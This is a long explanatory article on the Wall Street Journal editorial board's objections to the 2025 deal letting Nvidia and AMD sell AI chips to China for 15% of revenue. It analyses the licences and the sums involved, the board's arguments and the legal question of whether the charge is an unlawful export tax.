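# The Wall Street Journal editorial board on the 15% Nvidia and AMD chip deal with China

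## How the 15% deal came about

In August 2025 the administration of President Donald Trump agreed to let the American chip designers Nvidia and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) sell certain artificial-intelligence chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue from those sales. The deal covered Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, which the companies had made less powerful than their best chips to comply with earlier US export limits. The Wall Street Journal's editorial board, which writes the newspaper's unsigned editorials, attacked the arrangement as an export tax that Congress had never authorised. The strength of that charge depends partly on what the companies got for the money and whether the government ever turned the deal into a formal rule.

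### The chips and the licences

AI chips do the arithmetic behind systems such as ChatGPT. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers until the model predicts its training data well, and running it means using those numbers to process each user's request. Both jobs consist mostly of multiplications that can be done at the same time, which suits graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that engineers first built to draw video-game images. Besides calculating quickly, a chip has to fetch numbers from memory fast enough to avoid sitting idle, and the rate at which it can do this is its memory bandwidth. Large models need many chips at once, so performance also depends on interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which chips can pass results to one another. The export rules for China cover all three measures, as Nvidia (2026) explained in a quarterly filing, and a designer can sometimes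 reduce one while keeping another.

A company that wants to sell a restricted chip to China needs an export licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. BIS can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions, and AMD warned investors in its annual report for 2025 that it had no assurance of a timely answer. The licences that AMD eventually received covered only one product and certain customers in China. Because the sale is illegal without a licence, the government has a good deal of leverage over a company with a large stock of chips designed for China.

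Washington restricted chip sales to China mainly for military reasons. Officials feared that China's armed forces would get powerful GPUs and use them in advanced weaponry, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2025). Ruwitch (2025) reported for the public broadcaster NPR, in *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip*, that they also worried more broadly about sharpening China's technological edge. Trump's first administration began restricting high-end chips, and President Joe Biden's went much further. In August 2022, the Biden administration imposed a licence requirement on Nvidia's A100 and H100. In October 2023, it set new performance thresholds that covered more products and extended the requirement to buyers anywhere in the world whose parent company is based in China.

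Nvidia and AMD kept designing less capable chips to meet whatever limits the rules set. Nvidia made the H20, and AMD made the MI308, which BNN Bloomberg's *AMD chief says company ready to pay 15 per cent tax* (2025) describes as a downgraded version of AMD's MI300X series.

### From the April stop to the August bargain

On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to ship the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, so Nvidia could not avoid it by renaming the chip or slightly reducing its specifications. AMD's MI308 came under a new licence requirement the same month. Sales stopped because the licences did not come, although neither measure was formally a ban. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and supplies it had already committed to buy (Nvidia, 2025), and AMD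 took a charge of about $800 million.

In July the administration reversed itself. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the change to a trade agreement with China on rare-earth magnets, according to the Associated Press's *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump’s chip deal sets new pay-to-play precedent for U.S. exporters* reports, citing a person who works closely with the administration, that Trump's allies had also been fighting among themselves over whether to cut China off from advanced technology completely or back the American firms that wanted to sell there.

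In the July announcement, the companies received only a promise of licences. On August 5, AMD said BIS was still reviewing its applications and left the MI308 out of its revenue forecast, and AMD's shares fell about 5% in late trading (Taipei Times, 2025).

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump at the White House the next day, August 6, and agreed to the 15% payment. The Commerce Department began granting licences two days later. Tripp Mickle of The New York Times reported this sequence, citing people familiar with the deal, and the blogger John Gruber quoted his report at length. The Inquirer dates a Huang visit to August 8. Either Huang went twice or one of the dates is wrong, but both accounts place the licences and the payment agreement in the same week.

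News of the payment broke on August 10. The Wall Street Journal's newsroom, which is separate from its editorial board, reported that AMD had reached the same agreement for the MI308. It said the payments could total billions of dollars, but that the financial structure was still unsettled.

Trump confirmed the deal at a press conference on August 11. By Trump's account, Huang asked for relief from the restrictions and Trump answered, "I want 20 percent if I'm going to approve this for you." Huang replied, "Would you make it 15?", and they settled on that figure. Trump called the H20 "obsolete" and said he wanted the cut "because I'm giving you a release." He also floated the sale of a reduced version of Nvidia's far stronger Blackwell chip for a cut of 30% to 50%, which suggests that the percentage he wanted rose with the quality of the chip.

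The account of the haggling comes only from Trump. Nvidia said only that it follows the rules the government sets, and a spokesperson did not confirm the 15% figure to Ruwitch. Trump did not mention AMD at the press conference, but White House officials confirmed to the Inquirer that the deal covered it. AMD appears to have received the rate that Nvidia, its larger rival, negotiated.

### What 15% was worth

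In the quarter that ended on April 27, 2025, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s and missed out on another $2.5 billion because of the April stop. Without the stop, it would have sold about $7.1 billion, and the government's 15% share would have been $1.065 billion. At Trump's opening figure of 20%, the share would have been $1.42 billion, so the five-point reduction Huang negotiated would have saved Nvidia roughly $355 million a quarter at that level of sales.

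The 15% applied to revenue, so it would have taken a larger share of profit. Across all its products, Nvidia's gross profit was about 72% of revenue in the quarter to July 2025. If the H20's margin was similar (it may well have been lower), the payment would have taken about a fifth of the gross profit on each chip.

The Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, cited a second estimate, from a Wall Street research firm, that the government would collect about $2 billion. To yield that much at 15%, the companies would have had to sell about $13.3 billion of chips, a little under two quarters of H20 sales at the early-2025 pace. The center did not say what period the estimate covered. If it covered a full year, the firm expected sales at about half the earlier pace, even with AMD's chips included. That would have been plausible, since the center itself argued that the charge would raise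 the price of American chips in China and push buyers toward smuggling, middlemen or Chinese substitutes.

### What existed on paper

On August 27, two and a half weeks after the press conference, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, described the deal to investors much more tentatively. She said the government had expressed an "expectation" of receiving 15% of H20 revenue but "has not published a regulation codifying such requirement." *Nvidia still isn't sure if it can sell chips to China* (Gordon, 2025) also cites a warning in the company's quarterly filing that any request for a share of revenue might expose Nvidia to litigation, raise its costs and help competitors that had no such arrangement. Meanwhile, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was presenting the deal as a model for other companies.

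A published regulation would have had to specify what counts as revenue, when payment is due and which agency collects it. It would also have named the legal authority for the charge, the point critics pressed hardest. The government could have written the 15% into the individual licences instead, and those are not public. But a company whose licence required payment would more likely have told investors about a requirement than an expectation, so the wording suggests that the licences contained no such term.

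Nvidia shipped no H20s to Chinese customers in the quarter to July 27, as its licences date from August. Kress said H20 revenue could reach $5 billion the following quarter if geopolitical obstacles cleared, and 15% of that would have been $750 million. The obstacles remained, and Nvidia's filing for the quarter to October 26 reported about $50 million of H20 revenue under the licences. The filing also said that officials now expected "15% or more" of licensed sales, and that there was still no regulation. The management's discussion in the annual report that Nvidia filed in February 2026 put H20 revenue under the licences at about $60 million, and its account of the year's developments no longer mentioned the 15%.

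Nvidia explained in its August 2026 filing that Beijing had restricted the sales. The filing's export-control section does not mention the 15%, but it describes a 25% charge on the H200, a stronger chip that Trump agreed in December 2025 to release. Unlike the 15%, this charge is an import tariff, which applies because the chips must pass through the United States for inspection on their way to China.

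AMD is more likely than Nvidia to have paid something. BNN Bloomberg reported that its chief executive, Lisa Su, said on December 4, 2025 that the company had licences for some MI308 shipments and was prepared to pay the 15% if it made them. AMD booked about $390 million of MI308 revenue from China in the quarter that ended on December 27, and 15% of that is $58.5 million. According to Sun (2026), Su told analysts that this revenue came from orders placed earlier in 2025 that had been waiting for a licence, and the company forecast only about $100 million more for the first quarter of 2026.

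Yet in its annual report, filed in February 2026 after those shipments, AMD used nearly the same language as Nvidia had in its autumn filings. AMD wrote that officials had "expressed an expectation" of 15%, that the government had published no regulation "to date", and that "any request" for a share of revenue could lead to litigation. That wording would be odd if AMD had already sent the Treasury tens of millions of dollars. Still, AMD could have included a payment of that size in its general costs without listing it separately, and Su's stated willingness to pay is some evidence that it did pay.

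Based on the filings, it appears that the government never codified the 15% and that neither company has disclosed paying it. Nvidia's $60 million and AMD's $390 million in sales total $450 million, so full payment would have been only $67.5 million, about a thirtieth of the $2 billion in the Wall Street estimate.

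## What the editorial board argued

The Wall Street Journal's editorial board responded to the deal on August 11, 2025, the day Trump confirmed it. The news site Raw Story covered the editorial in *'It's not pretty'*, and the free-market economics blog Cafe Hayek reproduced three passages in *Some Links*. The quoted passages concern what the government was doing to two American companies and don't mention what China might do with an H20 chip.

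Other Journal writers described the deal differently. Reporters Amrith Ramkumar and Robbie Whelan, whose news story Gruber quoted, called the agreements "unusual" but offered no judgment of their own. James Freeman, who writes a signed column, argued that taxing exports on top of imports would make it nearly impossible to find a coherent growth strategy. He also thought the money could tempt American officials to tolerate the Chinese Communist Party's abuses.

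Outside contributors to the same opinion pages debated whether to sell the chips at all. In July, Aaron Ginn argued for selling H20s. Michael Sobolik replied in *Giving China Chips Derails Trump Decoupling* that people on Ginn's side were ignoring decades of experience. A second reply to Ginn, *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (2025), ran on August 10 and said the H20 controls had worked until Huang's lobbying undid them. The board's own argument in August had a different starting point from the contributors'.

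### The case against the fee

The board began with tariffs. In its view, Trump treated them as a toll that he alone could set for access to the American market, and he was now charging American companies for the "purported privilege" of exporting. The word "purported" implies that companies don't ordinarily need to buy a right to sell their products abroad. That is only partly true of the H20, because since April Nvidia had needed a government licence to sell it to China. But the government had justified the licence requirement on security grounds, and it doesn't follow that officials may sell the licence. The board's complaint depends on this last point, which is missing from the quoted passages.

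The board made its legal argument in one sentence, calling the payment "an export tax that Congress didn't authorize." It could have made a stronger argument, because the Constitution forbids export taxes even if Congress approves them. The Washington Post's editorial board noted the ban the same day in a piece that iNFOnews' *Editorial Roundup* reprinted. The Journal's board also assumed that the payment was a tax, but most of the legal dispute is about whether it was.

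The board then asked where the money would go. The administration had not made clear whether it would reduce the deficit, spend the money or put it into a sovereign wealth fund, a government-owned investment fund. The last possibility mattered most to the board's wider argument, because the government could use money from one set of companies to buy into others. Two weeks later Kevin Hassett, Trump's top economic adviser, said the president was interested in such a fund, according to *Republicans discover socialism isn't so bad when they do it* (Condon, 2025). Hassett did not tie the chip money to the fund, and judging by the sales Nvidia and AMD have disclosed, there was very little chip money to invest.

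The board doubted that either company would sue, guessing that sales in China mattered more to them than the principle that the government "can't willy-nilly shake down companies." The arithmetic supports that guess. If the payment took about a fifth of Nvidia's gross profit on each H20, suing to recover it would have risked the other four-fifths, and Nvidia would have been suing the government that issues the licences.

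The board also called the arrangement "political extortion", which is harder to reconcile with Huang negotiating a lower rate and gaining a profitable line of business. The best support for the term is that the government had itself stopped the sales in April and was now charging to let them resume. Such a deal can leave a company better off than the day before but still worse off than in March. The quoted passages don't mention the April stop or the July reversal, although both would have strengthened the board's case.

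In its last prediction, the board asked whether any Republican would object and answered, "Alas, probably not." At least one had already objected to the chip sales themselves. Sobolik recounted that John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, warned Lutnick in July that the H20 outperformed China's domestic alternatives. When the government took a stake in the chipmaker Intel later in August, the Republican senators Rand Paul and Thom Tillis criticised it, but Condon also found many Republicans silent. The board therefore seems to have been too pessimistic about individual Republicans but roughly right about the party. Axios' *Trump's command capitalism playbook signals a new economic era* (2025) reported that chief executives were quiet too.

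### Intel and the larger complaint

The board described the chip payment as part of a "mosaic" of Trump extending the state into more of the private economy. A much larger intervention followed on August 22, when Trump announced that the government would take a stake of about 10% in Intel. The administration converted $8.9 billion in promised federal money into shares, most of it from the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories.

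The board had attacked the plan before the deal closed, in *The Nationalization of Intel?* (2025). Intel lost $18.8 billion in 2024 and was planning to cut more than 20,000 jobs. The board expected a government shareholder to make such cuts harder, since politicians don't like to preside over layoffs and plant closures. It cited the French carmaker Renault and Amtrak, the American passenger railway, which has struggled to end money-losing routes because members of Congress from rural areas defend them. The board was almost as critical of the Biden administration, whose announcement of Intel's subsidies had focused on child care for workers and barely mentioned plans to improve manufacturing.

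In a second editorial, published after the announcement, the board acknowledged that the government would take no seat among Intel's directors and would mostly vote with them. It still thought that public backing would ease the pressure on Intel to compete, and it cited the same effect as one reason Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation, China's partly state-owned chipmaker, had struggled. "Washington is becoming Chinatown," it wrote, in a passage that Mediaite's *Biden 'Never Nationalized Companies'* quoted. The board also objected to a Commerce Department proposal to tax patents according to their value, arguing, as it had about the chip payment, that Congress had not authorised it.

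This editorial also gave Republicans a practical reason to care. In a passage quoted in Raw Story's *'Washington is becoming Chinatown'*, the board suggested that a future Democratic president would inherit the Intel stake and could use it for the left's purposes, perhaps by directing Intel's profits into low-income housing. The same reasoning applies to the chip payment, since a later president could use the precedent of charging 15% for a licence to demand something other than money.

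The board called all this "corporate statism". Greg Ip, a Journal columnist, preferred "state capitalism", which he defined as a hybrid in which the state guides the decisions of nominally private companies. His examples included the 15% payment, Trump's demand that Intel's chief executive resign, and the "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which gives Washington a veto over some of the company's decisions.

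The chip payment does not fit either label well. The government received no shares in Nvidia or AMD, no vote and no say over what they design. *State Capitalism in America*, Sandler's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, distinguishes three roles for the state: investor, which buys into companies; broker, which arranges their deals; and rentier, which collects money for access to something it controls. Intel belongs mainly in the first category and the 15% payment in the last. A rentier can collect money without running anything, so the board's phrase "government control of private business" overstates what the payment did by itself. The board's argument about dependence is stronger, because a company that will need another licence next year has a reason to keep the president happy.

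ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, took a similar position in *Don't Let Washington Turn Tech Companies Into Amtrak* (2025). It opposed the deals but thought some critics had overstated the case. The Journal put a question mark after "nationalization," but that is still a strong word for a 10% holding without a board seat.

The government was already asking companies for a share of their gains under Biden. The first round of CHIPS funding required companies that received direct grants to share excess profits. Sandler treats this as the closest parallel to the recent deals, but notes that its designers meant it mainly to encourage companies to give honest forecasts. The requirement was also part of an open programme with published rules, whereas Trump and Huang settled the 15% between themselves.

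The board predicted that state backing would hold Intel back, but the early signs point the other way. Intel's shares rose from $24.80 on the day of the deal to $36.59 on October 6, 2025, according to a Yahoo Finance article reprinted in the Connecticut Debate Association's *THBT the US government should buy equity stakes in private companies* (2025). In July 2026 the Journal's own newsroom ran a story headlined *The White House Made Fixing Intel Its Pet Project. It's Working* (2026). One possible explanation would still fit the board's view. Scott Lincicome, a trade expert at the libertarian Cato Institute, had told Condon that Intel might gain customers who simply wanted to stay on Trump's good side, in which case higher sales would be little evidence of better chips.

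### The case for taking a share

Officials defended the Intel stake as a fair return for taxpayers. Lutnick said Trump had taken money Biden "was going to just give away" and turned it into "equity for the American people." Bessent spoke of creating assets for the public rather than debt. Senator Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist who opposes Trump on most things, agreed, arguing that if taxpayers give billions of dollars to a large, profitable company, they have a right to a reasonable return.

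This is a good argument about Intel, and the board's editorials don't fully answer it. Congress had already approved the subsidies, so the choice was between giving Intel the money for nothing and getting shares in return. The board would have preferred no subsidy, but that wasn't an option. The argument applies poorly to the 15% payment, which is hard to call a return on the public's investment because the government put no money into the H20 or the MI308. In exchange for its share, the government lifted a restriction it had imposed for security reasons, and Trump himself justified his cut by the "release" he was granting.

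A White House official gave Condon a narrower defence, saying the deals with Intel, Nvidia and U.S. Steel were one-offs, necessary because those companies matter so much to national security. The official also said the deals were no stranger than stopping American manufacturers from selling fighter jets to China, but the comparison doesn't quite work because the government refuses those sales rather than taking a percentage of them. The board was right that the deals formed a pattern. Trump promised to make such deals "all day long", Hassett expected more transactions in other industries, and by October the government had announced stakes in two mining companies, Lithium Americas and Trilogy Metals.

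Supporters on the populist right accept the pattern and think it wise. Daniel McCarthy, a conservative writer, argued that a school of thought on the American right had backed industrial policy this bold for decades. He cited William F. Buckley Jr., who concluded in 1952 that conservatives would have to put up with a more centralised Washington to resist the Soviet Union. On this view, China's $1.3 trillion state investment fund calls for a similar concession now. The American Spectator's *Trump's Intel Holding* added that the world's most formidable companies are Chinese firms that grew up under state protection, so it is odd to warn that government backing weakens a company.

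The disagreement is about why Chinese companies succeed. Ip (2025), in *The U.S. Marches Toward State Capitalism With American Characteristics*, cited the economist Barry Naughton's finding that China's rapid growth since 1979 came from market sources, and observed that growth slowed as Xi Jinping reimposed state control. In December, the board similarly blamed Beijing's semiconductor policy for "colossal waste and corruption." That evidence counts against copying China across a whole economy, but it doesn't settle whether a government can usefully prop up one strategically important company, which was McCarthy's more modest idea for Intel.

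### From the fee to the chips

The board's August objection to the fee did not depend on the H20 being harmful, but by December 10, 2025, when it published *Trump Says Chips Ahoy to Xi Jinping* (2025), its main worry was the chip sale itself. Trump had just agreed to let Nvidia sell China the stronger H200 for a 25% cut, and most of the editorial discussed how the chip would help Chinese AI developers and how much computing power American ones would lose. The board conceded that making China dependent on American chips was the other side's "best argument" and then tried to rebut it. The editorial opened by mocking the 25% cut as a poor bargain. Near the end, it repeated that the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress, but it complained more sharply that Trump was "trading national security for pennies on the dollar."

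The board also revisited the August deal, more gently than it had written at the time. It recalled that the administration had "at least" claimed then that China would ease its controls on rare-earth magnets in return, although Beijing tightened its rare-earth restrictions again in October. Lutnick had offered that justification in July, for resuming licensing, before anyone had announced a payment. The board treated the two events as one and again left out the April stop.

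In early 2026 the board wrote about state capitalism again, this time over minerals. The Commerce Department had said it would lend $1.3 billion to USA Rare Earth, a mining and magnet company, and give it another $277 million directly, in exchange for a stake of about 10%. The board objected to the stake and to the administration investing in some of the same companies as a fund connected to the president's son, Donald Trump Jr. The passages in Raw Story's *'It's a mistake'* don't mention the chip payment. In them, the board wanted Washington instead to develop mines with allies, speed up permits and guarantee government purchases of rare earths. A purchase guarantee intervenes substantially in a market, so the board was evidently willing to have the government support an industry against China, as long as it did not become a part-owner.

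## Whether the payment is an unlawful export tax

In both August and December 2025, the Journal's editorial board rested its legal case on Congress's power to tax. Critics of the deal also cited the Constitution's Export Clause, which bars even Congress from taxing exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), under which BIS licenses exports. ECRA forbids charging a fee for a licence application.

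Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, agreed with the critics. He told House members on December 2, 2026 that officials had expected the 15% and that Nvidia refused "because there's no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing." Teter cited both ECRA and the constitutional ban, according to Gooding's *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* (2026), and said of the few H20s Nvidia had shipped, "we didn't pay any 15 percent." The Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript* (2026) confirms that he was under oath. Nvidia reported roughly $60 million of H20 revenue, 15% of which would have been about $9 million. Teter's account is hard to reconcile with reports that Huang had agreed to pay, unless Huang agreed on a number at the White House and the lawyers objected afterwards.

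### The three objections

The board bases its objection on Article I of the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to collect taxes and duties. Agencies can still charge for services. In *National Cable Television Association v. United States*, the Supreme Court distinguished fees that cover the cost of a particular service from charges that raise general revenue, and it read the statute on agency fees as permitting only the first kind. Dong (2026) argues in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* that the 15% was meant to raise revenue, since Trump said he wanted Huang "to pay us as a country something."

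The Export Clause goes further than the board did. It reads, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." On the Tax Notes podcast *The Nvidia Deal and Taxing Exports*, the historian Joseph Thorndike explained that Southern states, which did most of the exporting in 1787, wanted the ban partly because they feared Congress would use export taxes to attack slavery. The drafters considered protecting only some goods but chose a blanket ban.

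ECRA's ban is narrower. Under section 4815(c), "no fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. The government could reply that the 15% is due on sales, after BIS has finished considering the application. But Trump described the percentage as his price for approving the sale, which ties the money directly to the approval.

For the August deal, this is probably the strongest of the three objections. It doesn't require a court to decide a constitutional question, and it applies wherever the chips come from, which matters because the H20 and the MI308 are mostly made in Taiwan. It still carries some risk. No court seems to have interpreted the fee ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). ECRA also shields BIS from most ordinary lawsuits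 over its decisions. Dong responds that courts can still stop an agency that breaks a clear and mandatory prohibition, and that the plaintiffs in two earlier cases against BIS could not point to one.

The board's argument ranks second of the three. The board gives it only one sentence, but it is stronger than that suggests because it also applies to chips from Taiwan. The Export Clause is the most absolute of the three, but it may not apply to those chips at all.

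### How courts tell a tax from a fee

The Supreme Court has read the Export Clause broadly. In *Fairbank v. United States* (1901), it struck down a tax on the shipping documents for exported goods, holding that the clause also forbids "any tax which directly burdens the exportation." The government therefore can't avoid the ban by taxing something that every export needs, and a licence to sell H20s in China can fairly be described that way.

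In *United States v. IBM* (1996), the Supreme Court applied that principle to a federal tax IBM had paid on insurance premiums for goods it was shipping abroad. The government argued that the tax was valid because it did not single out exports. The Court held that a tax on goods on their way out of the country is invalid even if it treats domestic and foreign trade alike. The 15% payment does not treat them alike, since it applies only to sales to China.

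The government can charge exporters a user fee, which the Court defines as "compensation for Government-supplied services, facilities, or benefits." Docking fees at a public port are the standard example. The government could argue that a licence to sell in China is a benefit, since it is obviously worth a great deal to Nvidia. But the charge also has to match the exporter's use of what the government supplies. In *U.S. Shoe* (1998), the Court rejected a charge on cargo leaving American ports that Congress had approved as a user fee, because it bore "the indicia of a tax," as the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China* recounts. The charge depended on the cargo's value, which is a poor guide to how much a ship uses a harbour.

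A charge set as a percentage of revenue fails for the same reason. Suppose BIS reviews two applications to sell the same chip to the same buyer, one for $1 million of chips and the other for $1 billion. The reviews might take similar work, but the payments would be $150,000 and $150 million. Dong reaches the same conclusion by applying the test from *Trafigura Trading LLC v. United States*, in which a federal appeals court considered whether a charge depends on the quantity or value of the exports and how closely it corresponds to the government's services.

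Teter's testimony makes the user-fee argument even harder to defend. He said Trump was "casting around" and asking how an extra 5, 10, 15 or 25 percent would affect Nvidia's business. An official trying to recover the cost of reviewing licences would have asked BIS what the reviews cost.

### The defences

Clark Packard, a trade researcher at the Cato Institute, disliked the deal but thought it was probably legal. In Reason's *Trump Administration Plans To Tax More American Companies on Overseas Sales* (2025), he relied partly on *Peck & Co. v. Lowe*, a 1918 case in which the Supreme Court let the government collect ordinary income tax on a company's export profits. Ilya Somin, a law professor who was suing the administration over its tariffs, replied in a piece that the Cato Institute carried. He is clearly right that *Peck* protects a general tax that treats export income like any other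 income, whereas the 15% applied to two companies' sales of particular chips to one country.

Packard's argument about geography is much stronger. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes the H20 and the MI308 mainly in Taiwan, and a chip shipped directly from there to China has arguably never been "exported from any State." Dong, who thinks the whole arrangement is illegal, concedes that some cases support this reading and that the Supreme Court has not settled the question. The argument does not answer the objection under ECRA, because American export controls also cover foreign-made goods with more than a minimal amount of American content.

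Packard also noted that the Export Clause limits Congress, whereas the president imposed this charge. The clause is among the limits on Congress's powers, but a president acting without Congress needs his own taxing power, and the Constitution doesn't give him one. Packard acknowledged a serious separation-of-powers problem but set it aside, even though that problem is the board's entire objection.

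In February 2026, the Supreme Court weakened this defence further. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, it held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president "regulate" imports and exports in an emergency, does not authorise tariffs. It reasoned in part that if "regulate" included the power to tax, the statute would violate the Export Clause, as Cleary Trade Watch's *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs* (2026) explains. The Court thus assumed that the clause forbids an export tax that a president imposes under power delegated by Congress. It did not need to consider a president who taxes exports without statutory authority, but the board's objection would apply directly to that case.

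Another defence is that Nvidia and AMD agreed to a bargain that left them better off, and that nobody forced them to sell chips to China. The Tax Policy Center doubted that a payment is optional if a company can't get a licence without it. Robert Goulder, who appeared with Thorndike on the Tax Notes podcast, compared the payment to a sales tax, which people can also avoid by not making the sale. Somin added that if consent were enough, the government could charge a consenting company extra for protection from foreign attack or criminals.

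Teter testified that Nvidia received licences, shipped some chips and paid nothing. The payment was therefore less compulsory in practice than critics assumed in 2025. But Nvidia refused to pay because it thought the demand was illegal, which weakens the argument that companies consented to the payment.

The best argument for the deal is that the government could have refused the sales outright. Eric Talley, a law professor at Columbia, told Fortune (2025) that a ban is economically equivalent to a tax of "infinity percent", so a 15% levy is less extreme. But in ECRA, Congress allowed the executive to deny a licence and forbade it to charge for considering one, even though denial is the harsher measure. This is sensible because a government that earns nothing from licences has less reason to restrict a product merely to sell the exemption. Talley also thought the deal had "the smell of a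 governmental shakedown", because the threat of a ban made 15% look tolerable.

### Who could sue

The board predicted that neither company would sue, and neither appears to have done so. The Congressional Research Service also thinks the sellers might stay out of court to protect their licences. Nvidia declined to pay, which the board did not foresee. Without a regulation or a bill, the company had little to challenge, and keeping quiet put fewer licences at risk than a lawsuit would have.

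Anyone else who sued would need standing, which in federal court means showing a concrete injury that the challenged act caused and a ruling could fix. Dong lists many possible plaintiffs. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers now face an American competitor, cloud companies may lose Chinese customers who can buy chips instead of renting them, and American AI developers compete with the Chinese firms that receive the chips. American buyers might also wait longer or pay more for chips because Chinese orders use up scarce supply.

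In the case of the H20, these claims share the weakness of assuming that the licences resulted from the payment, so that striking it down would end both the licences and the competition. Trump's remarks support that assumption, but Nvidia kept its licences without paying. A court might well cancel the charge and leave the licences in place, and the competitors would gain nothing. Many of the injuries would also be hard to find, because so few H20s reached China.

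Chinese buyers have a stronger legal position because the Supreme Court has let customers challenge a tax on their supplier, and because the buyers would want to remove only the charge. Dong thinks they would rather pay it and get the chips.

States could claim lost tax revenue. A state typically taxes a share of a company's net income based on its sales there, and a payment to Washington reduces that income. If AMD paid the full $58.5 million on its reported MI308 sales, a state with an 8% rate and a tenth of AMD's sales would lose a small but specific amount, about $468,000. Goulder thought California might be interested, given how often its governor sues the Trump administration. Teter's testimony seems to rule out this claim for the H20, since Nvidia's income never fell.

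Two shareholders sued Nvidia in Delaware on January 14, 2026, over its agreements to pay the government, Montgomery (2026) reported in *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China*. They argued that ECRA forbids such payments, but they asked only for company records, so the suit could not by itself have ended the arrangement.

### The 25% charge becomes a tariff

On the same day, Trump's Proclamation 11,002 made the 25% charge on the H200 an import tariff, a legal form that the 15% never had. The tariff applied to a narrow group of advanced chips, including the H200 and AMD's MI325X. A BIS rule issued the next day allowed case-by-case licences for selling such chips to China if an independent laboratory in the United States tested them first. Customs therefore collects the 25% when an H200 arrives from Taiwan for testing.

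The BIS rule does not include the 25%. That separation helps the government argue that the tariff is not a licence fee, though the law firm Pillsbury describes the rule as implementing Trump's December announcement, which included the fee. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat who heard Teter's testimony, said that after Teter objected to the H20 payment, Trump had "designed a way to get around the Constitution". In the same interview, reported by Palmer (2026) in *Trump Hit With Explosive Claim After Secret Testimony*, Meeks said that Trump had first wanted 50% and that Huang had negotiated it down. Meeks opposes the president and was summarising someone else's testimony, but the order of events fits his account.

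The tariff gives the government a better answer to the board. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security, and the Supreme Court held in 1976 that this power includes charging money. The Court repeated in *Learning Resources* that Section 232 authorises duties. So Congress has approved tariffs of this general type, and the remaining question is whether this one actually adjusts imports.

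The exemptions suggest it doesn't. The proclamation spares chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, consumer products and public agencies, and lets the commerce secretary add more exemptions. Perhaps only chips bound for China pay the tariff, and they enter the country only because BIS requires the test. The Congressional Research Service observes that the government could be seen as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs." Supporters can answer that some chips for domestic use might still owe the tariff, that a company could avoid it by making its China-bound chips in the United States, and that courts have traditionally given presidents some latitude under Section 232.

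Overall, the tariff fixes much of the defect that the board identified but worsens the Export Clause problem, which the board never raised. ECRA also remains a problem, because a tariff under one statute may still be a fee "in connection with" a licence under another. An H20 could travel from Taiwan to China without touching American soil, but an H200 leaves for China from the United States, so the government loses its best defence of the August deal under the Export Clause. In *Thames & Mersey*, an earlier marine-insurance case that the Court refused to overrule in *IBM*, the justices considered the role that the thing taxed played in exporting. A court that did the same here could conclude that a tariff on chips imported only to be exported is an export tax. The government's best reply is that customs collects the money when the chips arrive, but no court has yet had to decide whether that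 is enough.

### Courts and Congress by late 2026

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on either charge. In a chip-smuggling case, a federal judge in Houston told prosecutors to produce internal White House material on the China chip deals, but the legality of the payments was not at issue. The judge withdrew the demand in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

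Little money has also been at stake. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia received a licence in February for a small number of H200s, subject to the 25% duty. In July, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

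Congress had the clearest power to settle the matter but seems not to have used it. A House bill, H.R. 6875, would generally bar licences to export certain chips to China unless Congress approved each one by law, but there is no sign that it passed. Moolenaar, the House China committee's chairman, said in August 2025 that he had "questions" about the deal's legal basis, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025). In November 2026, the senior Democrats on the two congressional tax committees opened an investigation of the administration's dealings with Nvidia. Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings* linked the investigation to Huang's resignation as chief executive, though Nvidia's directors later reinstated him. When Moolenaar released Teter's transcript on December 7, he and Brian Mast, who chairs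 the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called for further investigation and stronger export controls, but their statement did not mention the 15%.

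## Whether charging for licences undermines export controls

Even a lawful charge could damage export controls. Washington restricted the H20 because it considered the chip a security risk, and a payment to the Treasury does not change what the chip can do in China. The government shouldn't license a dangerous chip at any price or require a licence for a harmless one. Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) called this "a clear case of either all-in or all-out." Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, said the deal signalled to allies that American security principles were "negotiable for the right fee", according to *U.S.-China chip war* (Gordon, 2025).

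### Whether a percentage can track risk

The dilemma is slightly too simple, because few chips are wholly dangerous or wholly harmless. Gresser (2025) explained in *'Export control' decisions ought to be made on 'national security' grounds* that BIS ruled on 37,943 licence applications in fiscal 2023, about 100 a day, and that most such rulings are matters of judgment. Officials have to guess whether a refusal will slow an adversary down, push it to develop its own technology, or do both. They also have to consider how much of the lost revenue American companies would have spent on research.

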